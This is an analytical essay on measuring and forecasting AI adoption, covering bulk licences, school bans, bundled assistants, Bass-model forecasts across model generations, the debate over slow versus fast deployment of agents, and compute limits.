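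Bulk licences create a different kind of step. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that California State University would provide a version of ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. In August it offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. A curve of licences would jump when such a contract began and might drop when it ended, whether or not people used the tool. At $1 per agency, even the decision to buy is weak evidence of how much the buyer values it.

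Some bulk purchases end quickly. The Los Angeles school district launched Ed, an AI platform built for its students, in March 2024, and it failed within months. The launch and the closure would both appear as sharp steps in a curve of students with access.

### A forced switch at Microsoft

An employer can also order its staff to change tools, as Microsoft did when it told most of its engineers to move from Claude Code to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' data end before the switch, which would have reduced Claude Code use for reasons unrelated to engineers' preferences.

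Suppose 1,000 engineers use Claude Code and 2,000 use Copilot CLI, which normally gains 100 users a month. If 800 engineers switch from Claude Code to Copilot CLI in one month, Copilot CLI gains 900 users, nine times its usual gain, but the number of people using at least one of the tools still rises by only 100. If a company publishes figures for just one of the tools, outsiders can't tell that the extra users came from the other.

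A forced switch could also inflate estimates of peer influence. The Microsoft model has separate effects for weeks and for divisions, but these don't account for a push by one division's leaders in a particular week. If they told everyone to start using Copilot CLI in week 9, engineers there would adopt it just after their coworkers had, and the model would count some of this as peer influence. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could have allowed for this with a separate effect for each division in each week, though that would have left less variation for estimating anything else.

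Microsoft opened Claude Code to its engineers in stages from late 2025, giving access to particular divisions and individuals. Total use across the company during that period would have reflected the growing number of people with access as well as engineers' choices.

### School bans as steps down

In September 2026, two large school districts restricted students' use of AI. New York City imposed a one-year pause on student use up to eighth grade, which covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of its students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High schools may still use AI to a limited extent, and the city made exceptions for students with disabilities and English learners. In Los Angeles, software now blocks all generative AI tools on students' district laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

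After a ban, the number of active users in the affected classrooms should drop sharply, unless many students had already stopped using the tools. A curve of cumulative adopters can never fall, so it would show only that new adoption had stopped. The generalised Bass model can't represent the drop either, because x(t) can't be negative. A ban fits better into the version of the Bass model in which users quit at a rate μ, with μ jumping on the day the ban starts.

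Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. The Los Angeles software doesn't block students' own phones, so a pupil can keep using ChatGPT at home after she stops using her school account. Both bans also began with the school year, when students' use normally recovers from the summer, so the fair comparison is with similar districts that reopened at the same time without a ban. The effect wouldn't be visible in ChatGPT's worldwide total, since 600,000 children are about 0.05% of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

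New York also lacks a good baseline for AI use in its schools. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials admitted having little hard data on it. The city was switching off AI features in 38 programs that schools already had, but hadn't said which ones. Some children may therefore have been using AI through bundled features without anyone counting them.

These districts have reversed themselves before. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and that New York blocked it on school devices and networks the next month. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said the district was considering a more permissive policy. An analyst who fitted a curve to school use in early 2023 would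 have mistaken the effect of a temporary ban for a lasting limit on adoption.

### Deliberate and accidental use of bundled assistants

The largest user counts for AI tools come from bundling. WhatsApp alone has more than 3 billion monthly users, so Meta's claim of 1 billion for Meta AI could be true even if only about a third of the people with access to the assistant triggered it in a given month.

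Accidental taps could make up a large share of a count of AI users. If 3 billion people open an app every day and each has a 1% chance of touching the AI button by mistake, the count would include about 30 million accidental users a day.

| Period | Chance of at least one accident | People counted as users |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1% | 30 million |
| One week | 6.8% | about 200 million |
| One month | 26% | about 780 million |

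Nobody in this example wants to use the assistant, yet the company could announce almost 800 million monthly users. Only about a quarter of them use it in any one week, whereas estimates suggest that well over half of ChatGPT's monthly users do. Companies that publish only a monthly figure for a bundled assistant withhold the weekly count, which would best indicate whether people chose to use it.

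Google's figures show how much adoption depends on whether people have to choose a tool. In July 2025 Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear automatically above search results, and just over 100 million for AI Mode, which people have to select. Google offered AI Mode mainly in the United States and India at the time, which explains some of the twentyfold gap but probably not all of it.

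Microsoft 365 subscribers can end up paying for an AI assistant they did not deliberately choose. In late 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the ordinary consumer plans for this package of office software and raised their price. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had not made it clear to about 2.7 million subscribers that they could keep a plan without Copilot at the old price. Payment is usually better evidence of a deliberate choice than a click, but it is weaker evidence when a subscription renews automatically with a new feature included.

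Businesses, by contrast, have to buy the full Microsoft 365 Copilot separately. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, compared with more than 450 million business seats for Microsoft 365, so paid adoption was still far below the limit set by the host product's user base. The 15 million figure counts seats that employers bought, and some of the staff who received one may never have opened Copilot.

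People who first use an AI tool by accident can later choose to use it. Epoch AI expects that integration into popular products could sustain or even speed up user growth, especially if Meta makes AI a habit within messaging. To see whether this is happening, an analyst would need the share of first-time users who come back a month later, which can't be calculated from the total number of users.

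### AI at work without the employer

Many workers started using AI without an employer mandate or AI bundled into other software. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of AI users had used it for work, while 18% said their job provided a chatbot.

The gap alone doesn't prove that workers found AI for themselves, because another 18% were unsure whether they had access through their job. Employer access could explain every user if all of them had it and everyone with access used AI for work, but that seems very unlikely. If people who were unsure had access about as often as people who knew, roughly 22% of AI users had it. Even if all of those users used AI for work, about two in five people using AI for work would have found it for themselves. The share would be higher if some people ignored the tool their employer provided.

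Occupation made less difference than Epoch AI expected. Among AI users, 34.6% of those in office jobs had used AI for work, compared with 25.8% of those in manual jobs that don't involve customers. Employers probably buy far more chatbot licences for office staff than for warehouse staff, so the small gap is some further evidence that workers found the tools on their own.

Earlier use also makes employers' decisions look more effective than they are. Suppose 300 of a firm's 1,000 employees already use ChatGPT through personal accounts. The firm buys 1,000 seats, and in the first month 500 people log in, including all 300. A curve of licences rises by 1,000 and a curve of company accounts by 500, but only 200 people have started using AI.

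## What adoption curves imply for forecasts of AI deployment

In July 2025, Epoch AI used the adoption curves of older household technologies to estimate how quickly a product launched in 2022 would spread. The trend implied that it would take about 8 years to reach 10% of the US population, 10.5 years to reach 30% and 13 years to reach 70%. ChatGPT spread much faster, with weekly users reaching 10% of the population in just under two years and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 30% about six months later.

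Epoch AI already knew how fast ChatGPT had spread when it did this calculation, so it was testing the method, and the result was off by a factor of four. Much of the error comes from the choice of comparison. Epoch AI included only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, most of them consumer electronics. Newer products in this group went from 10% to 70% much faster than older ones, but took no less time to reach the first 10%. The 8-year figure is roughly how long early adoption takes for devices that people have to buy, so it is a poor guide to how fast a free website spreads.

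### Checking the forecast of 80% by 2028

Epoch AI also fitted a sigmoid to Ramp's data on the share of US businesses that pay for AI. After reweighting by industry, the share was approaching 40%, and the curve reached about 80% by 2028. Ramp's unadjusted share was 42% in June 2025, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, and 56.8% in October 2026, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

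The share rose 14.8 points in 16 months, or about 0.9 points a month. At that pace it would reach 80% around November 2028. If it instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the same two figures, it would reach 80% in the spring of 2029. Adoption is therefore nearly on track to meet the forecast if "by 2028" means the end of that year, and about a year behind if it means the beginning.

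This check is rough because Ramp changed its method in 2026 and its sample grew from more than 30,000 businesses to more than 85,000. The recent trend is also unclear. The monthly gains Kharazian reported, 0.66 points in September and 1 point in October, imply a share of about 55% in August, but TechInformed reported 56% for July. Either the share dipped or Ramp revised its figures.

The series has also twice appeared to level off before rising again. In June 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that corporate adoption seemed to be levelling off after ten months of growth. The share fell that month for the first time, by half a percentage point, and in November it stalled at 45%. An analyst who fitted an S-curve either time might well have put the ceiling below 50%, a level the share passed the following March.

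### Short forecasts and long ones

Forecasts over a few months have done better. OpenAI's annualised revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was $13 billion in August 2025 and growing about 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that this trend would bring it to about $21 billion by the end of the year. It was actually $19 billion in mid-December. If the August figure dates from the end of that month, the trend implied about $20 billion by mid-December, an error of about 5%.

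Growth rates don't hold for long, though. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks payments made through Stripe to nearly 20,000 AI businesses. Their revenue was growing at 140% a year a few months before November 2026, and at about 80% a year in the 13 weeks to November 8. Over a full year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 2.4 and the second by 1.8.

Firms have also predicted their own use of AI well six months ahead. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they were using AI, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Actual use averaged 20.8% in the twelve weeks to July 12 and 23.3% in the twelve weeks to October 4.

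Companies were much worse at predicting what AI would do to their workforce. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to its global survey in mid-2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's head count within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has since risen to 39%. If the ratio of reported to expected cuts stays the same, about 17% will report cuts. People can start using a tool in an afternoon, but running a department with fewer people means changing how it works, which an adoption curve doesn't measure.

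### How the assumed cause changes the forecast

Suppose an AI assistant has 3,000 users in a company of 10,000 people and gained 600 of them in the past month. Every row of the table uses these figures, but the one-year forecast depends on why people have been joining.

| Assumed cause | Further assumption | Users in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Word of mouth | 8,000 employees have some use for the assistant | about 7,700 |
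| Mandate | The company bought 4,000 seats and ordered those employees to use them | 4,000 |
| Bundling | The company adds the assistant to its email program next month | up to 10,000 counted, perhaps 3,000 of them by choice |
| Improving tools | The current version is good enough for 3,500 employees, and each of two new releases will add 1,500 | 6,500 |

When an organization mandates a tool, its purchasing department can give a better forecast than a fitted curve. If adoption is growing because the tools are improving, and the next two releases disappoint, the number of users levels off at 3,500 instead of reaching 6,500.

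The ceiling in the word-of-mouth row is also an assumption, because early data can't determine it. If there were only 5,000 potential users, the forecast would be 5,000. Economists have argued over this problem in lawsuits, where expert witnesses use adoption curves to estimate the sales a company would have made if the defendant hadn't harmed it. Rodriguez and Kucsma (2025), in *On the Use of the Bass Model for Forecasting Pecuniary Damages*, criticise an earlier study for choosing the peak in advance and then faulting the Bass model for its poor forecasts. They argue that assuming the peak amounts to assuming the conclusion.

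In their own test, the Bass model forecast better than a straight line. They simulated a product spreading through a network of 100 people, fitted both to the first five observations, and forecast the next twenty. The straight line's typical error was about seven times the Bass curve's. But they generated the data with a contagion process, so the test doesn't show that the Bass model would forecast better when the cause of the spread is unknown. So far, straight lines have described several real AI data series quite well, including working-age adults' use of generative AI.

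### A ceiling that rises

Roman and Bertolotti give a simple form for the case in which the ceiling moves. A technology's size y, which could stand for its performance, production or demand, grows logistically towards a ceiling u:

y′ = r·y(1 − y/u).

The ceiling on a technology's growth rises when related technologies are more developed than it is, and it never falls. Growth can therefore flatten for years and then resume because a related technology improved. Roman and Bertolotti note that this has happened in computing.

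If the ceiling grows at a steady rate g that is smaller than r, y eventually grows at the same rate and stays at the fraction 1 − g/r of the ceiling. With r = 1 and g = 0.2 a year, y settles at 80% of the ceiling and grows by about 20% a year. The early part of the curve mostly reveals r, but long-run growth equals g, so a long-range forecast of adoption becomes a forecast of how fast the tools, or the technologies around them, will improve.

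Ramp reasoned similarly when its index stalled in November 2025. Ramp linked the earlier growth to a large improvement in AI models whose effect had faded. It expected another burst only if models improved again or firms learned to use them better. The share then rose by almost 12 points in 11 months. New models came out in that period and firms gained experience, so the rise doesn't show which mattered more.

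### Successive generations

In 1987 John Norton and Frank Bass extended the Bass model to products that arrive in generations, such as computer chips. Each generation attracts some new buyers and also takes buyers from the one before it. Langrené and colleagues give the equations for three generations (their version of the last line has a misplaced bracket, corrected here):

S₁ = F(t₁)b₁[1 − F(t₂)]

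S₂ = F(t₂)[b₂ + F(t₁)b₁][1 − F(t₃)]

S₃ = F(t₃)[b₃ + F(t₂)(b₂ + F(t₁)b₁)]

F is the ordinary Bass curve, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times since each generation's launch, and F is zero before launch. Each b is the number of extra adopters a generation will eventually bring in, multiplied by how much each of them buys. In the first line, F(t₁)b₁ is the number who would be using generation 1 if nothing had replaced it, and 1 − F(t₂) is the share who haven't yet moved to generation 2. In the second line, generation 2 draws users from its own new adopters and from everyone who has taken up generation 1.

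The table treats the textbook values p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 as quarterly rates and applies them to three generations of a chatbot that launch a year apart. Generation 1 has 100 million potential users, and each later generation adds 50 million.

| Quarters since the first launch | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | All users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 8 | 50 | 27 | 0 | 77 |
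| 12 | 32 | 70 | 33 | 135 |
| 16 | 9 | 47 | 120 | 176 |

The number of generation 1 users peaks and then falls almost to zero, although the chatbot is thriving. A forecast based only on that column would predict a collapse. A Bass curve fitted to the first year's data, before generation 2 existed, would at best give the first ceiling of 100 million, while the true ceiling is 200 million.

Adding the three equations gives F(t₁)b₁ + F(t₂)b₂ + F(t₃)b₃, because people who switch are subtracted from one generation and added to another. Total use is therefore a sum of three Bass curves, similar to the three overlapping logistic curves in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*. The model can describe the effect of generations already released, but a forecaster has to guess how many people a future one will attract.

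The model also assumes that existing users switch as slowly as new ones join. In the table, only 23% of generation 1's users have moved to generation 2 a year after generation 2 launches. This assumption fits chatbots poorly, because AI companies run their systems on their own servers and can replace one for everyone in a day. It doesn't affect the total, but it would badly mislead anyone using the model to predict how soon people will have a new capability.

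### How fast existing users get a new model

Programmers who pay to use AI models in their own software switch to new versions quickly. Epoch AI found that on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. Gemini 2.0 Flash remained Google's most used model even after several 2.5 versions came out, but its share of Gemini use fell from 100% to under half in about a month. By comparison, it took five weeks for half of eligible iPhones to move from iOS 17 to iOS 18, and about five months for 70%.

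A quick switch to a better model still depends on its price and on whether people are allowed to use it. ChatGPT had about 20 million paying users out of 500 million in April 2025, so most people used weaker models or met tight limits on the best ones. According to OpenAI's December 2026 figures, about 8% of users pay, including those on business plans. Ramp found that the most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August 2026 to 45%, and some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The most capable models' share of spending is higher, at 69.5% in October, because they cost more per token.

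AI companies also decide who may use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. A capability can therefore reach millions of people on launch day for most subjects, while only approved organisations can use it for a few.

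### How fast new users join and organisations change

The share of working-age Americans who use generative AI has grown by about ten percentage points a year, and the share of Ramp's customers who pay for it by about eleven. Adoption differs more by industry than by company size, according to FRED Blog. Software and publishing firms lead, followed by finance, while construction is second to last and restaurants and hotels are last. A national forecast that assumes every industry will follow software's path will probably overestimate how fast AI spreads, because office workers in the leading industries have far more tasks that a chatbot can do.

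Reorganising work is the slowest part of adoption for organisations. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, but 44% said it was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Some 37% saw any effect on earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its impact significant.

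Similarly, NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the four-country survey of executives mentioned earlier, found that 69% of the firms used AI but that the effects on employment and productivity had been small.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* summarises economists' standard explanation for this gap. A technology useful in many industries pays off only after firms redesign their processes, retrain staff and reorganise departments. Accountants count that work as a current cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later, in a J-shaped curve. The lag after electrification lasted decades. The index assumes that firms bear most of an AI project's costs in the first 12 to 18 months and that the value arrives over 24 to 42 months. If that is about right, firms that began in 2025 wouldn't yet show much profit from AI in a survey from mid-2026.

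### Capability has risen faster than use

Tests of what AI can do have moved much faster than any of these measures. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects such as 3D product designs, data analysis, architectural drawings and video editing. Most came from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average project cost $633. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

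In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 three new models beat every earlier score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model released in November 2026, about twice the next best score in its table.

Over those 13 months the odds of success rose about 27-fold. The odds that a Ramp customer paid for AI rose about 80% in 16 months, while the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect on profit didn't change. The dates exaggerate this contrast. McKinsey finished its survey in June 2026, before most of the improvement on the index, so its 37% figure can't reflect what the newest agents do for firms.

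The index also leaves out much of what slows a company down. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed conversation with the client and required every brief to contain everything needed for the job. Inside a company, someone has to write that brief, find the files, give the agent permission to open them and check the result without a professional's finished version to compare it with. A score of 41% therefore doesn't mean a company could hand 41% of its projects to an agent.

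### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that people and institutions limit the speed of adoption. Hospitals, courts and banks need evidence that a system is reliable before they trust it with serious decisions, and that evidence accumulates slowly. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale.

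A tool can have many users and still be used very little. In 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only a few per cent of work hours at most. That share has since grown, but from a low level.

One reply is that hours are the wrong measure for agents. If an agent works overnight unsupervised, no employee will report spending time with it, however much it gets done. Another is that electricity is a poor comparison, because a factory had to buy motors and move its machines, while an AI agent can use the screens, documents and programs that an office already has.

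### The case for fast deployment of agents

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that chatbots are hard to integrate into a company's work but that a sufficiently capable agent would be easy to integrate. It would work like a new remote employee, with a company account and access to the same messages and files as other staff, so firms wouldn't need to redesign their work around it. He therefore expected the economic effect to arrive rather suddenly, when agents became good enough to make the effort of integration unnecessary.

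If this is right, the slow spread of chatbots is weak evidence about agents, and a curve fitted to chatbot use will miss the jump. Some spending has moved that quickly. Kharazian reports that customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly a third of organisations had decided not to buy a software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents.

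The share of smaller organisations scaling agents stayed at 22% from 2025 to 2026, while the share of those with revenue of at least $1 billion rose from 27% to 40%. If agents were as easy to add as employees, small firms should have taken them up quickly, since they have less to reorganise. Large companies have technical staff who can connect agents to their systems, so the gap suggests that integration still takes work. Agents as capable as those of late 2026 may need less of it, but the survey was too early to include them.

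Token use by day of the week is also evidence against widespread autonomy so far. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that if agents worked around the clock, token use would be spread evenly across the week, with about 14% on Sundays. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

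The pattern supports the claim that people start most of the work, but it is weaker evidence about how closely they supervise it. An engineer might give an agent a task on Tuesday morning and not check it until that evening, and all those tokens would fall on a working day. An agent that answers customers is busiest when customers are, even if no employee reads its replies. Taken as a measure of autonomy, the fall would also mean that business AI was more autonomous in 2025, when agents were much weaker. A likelier explanation is that programmers at start-ups, who often work weekends, made up more of the use then.

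Much of the disagreement is about whether agents can do the reorganising themselves, by writing the software that connects them to a company's systems, documenting its procedures and checking one another's work. If they can, they remove the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. This has gone furthest in software engineering, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. But a program can often test whether code works, and few other kinds of work can be checked so easily.

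New companies can also get round the limit, because a firm that starts with agents has nothing to reorganise. Venture-backed businesses already spend a median of $76 per employee a month on AI, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity. If new companies take business from older ones, AI could do much more of an industry's work while the share of firms using it hardly changes.

Evidence up to late 2026 fits the slow account better for most organisations and the fast account for software engineering. That could change quickly, because agents that complete two-fifths of the projects on a freelance benchmark are only weeks old. Rising Sunday use, faster scaling at small firms and an increase in McKinsey's 37% figure would each be a sign of such a change.

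### Limits from computing capacity

Fast deployment also requires enough computing capacity to run the agents. Epoch AI lists a shortage of capacity among the things that could slow adoption, along with regulation and the cost of reorganising work. User counts are a poor guide to how much capacity AI will need, because use per person can grow much faster than the number of users. OpenAI's chief executive said that token volume across its systems rose 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. ChatGPT's users grew about 2.5- to 3-fold over the same period, so tokens per user may have grown up to 20-fold.

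Spending per employee shows how far use could still rise. In October 2026 the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee, the top 10% of firms spent $801, and the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. Raising the median firm to $801 would multiply its spending by 49 without adding any adopters. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers, so demand for capacity depends heavily on whether the other businesses start to spend at similar levels.

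Falling token prices suggest that capacity wasn't the main constraint in 2026, since prices would normally rise in a severe shortage. Ramp reported a 41% fall earlier in the year, and Kharazian reports a further 21% fall in the month before the November update. But the average price also falls when firms choose cheaper models, which they may do because of what the best ones cost. About 20% of respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said that operating costs such as tokens had limited their use of AI.

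Capacity would matter most if Aschenbrenner's kind of agent arrived. Suppose an agent working for a full day uses as many tokens as 200 people chatting for a day. If 1% of a chatbot's users each set one such agent to work every day, total use would triple with no new users. The company would have to raise prices, limit use or build more data centres, and the first two would slow the agents' spread. A forecast of deployment therefore needs an estimate of use per person as well as a count of adopters.

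### What a forecast should state

Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, recommends reporting every adoption figure with its population, period and definition. A forecast also needs a ceiling on adoption, an assumed cause of its spread and a range of estimates.

A forecast of Ramp's index could predict the share of Ramp's business customers, not of all US firms, that pay for an AI product in a given month. It could start from the index's values of 42% in June 2025 and 56.8% in October 2026. It could assume that adoption grows because tools improve and firms copy one another, in unknown proportions, and that there are no new laws or price shocks. Because the ceiling on adoption is unknown, the forecast would give several possible values for it.

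| Assumption | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops now | 57% | 57% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 70% | 64% | 67% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 69% | 78% |
| Straight line at the recent pace | 70% | 81% |

The choice between the two logistic ceilings changes the forecast by 5 points for 2027 and by 11 for 2028. A reasonable range for the end of 2028 is therefore roughly 60% to 80%, and publishing only the last row would hide most of the uncertainty. The range should be even wider for outcomes further from the data, such as how many firms will let agents work unsupervised, because no series yet measures that directly.

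The forecaster should also say what evidence would show that the assumed cause of growth is wrong. If better tools are driving growth, the index should rise faster after major releases and stall when releases stop. If firms are copying one another, growth should continue through a quiet period for new models and slow first in industries where most firms already pay for AI tools. Recording these expectations in advance lets the forecaster later test the assumed cause as well as the accuracy of the final percentage.
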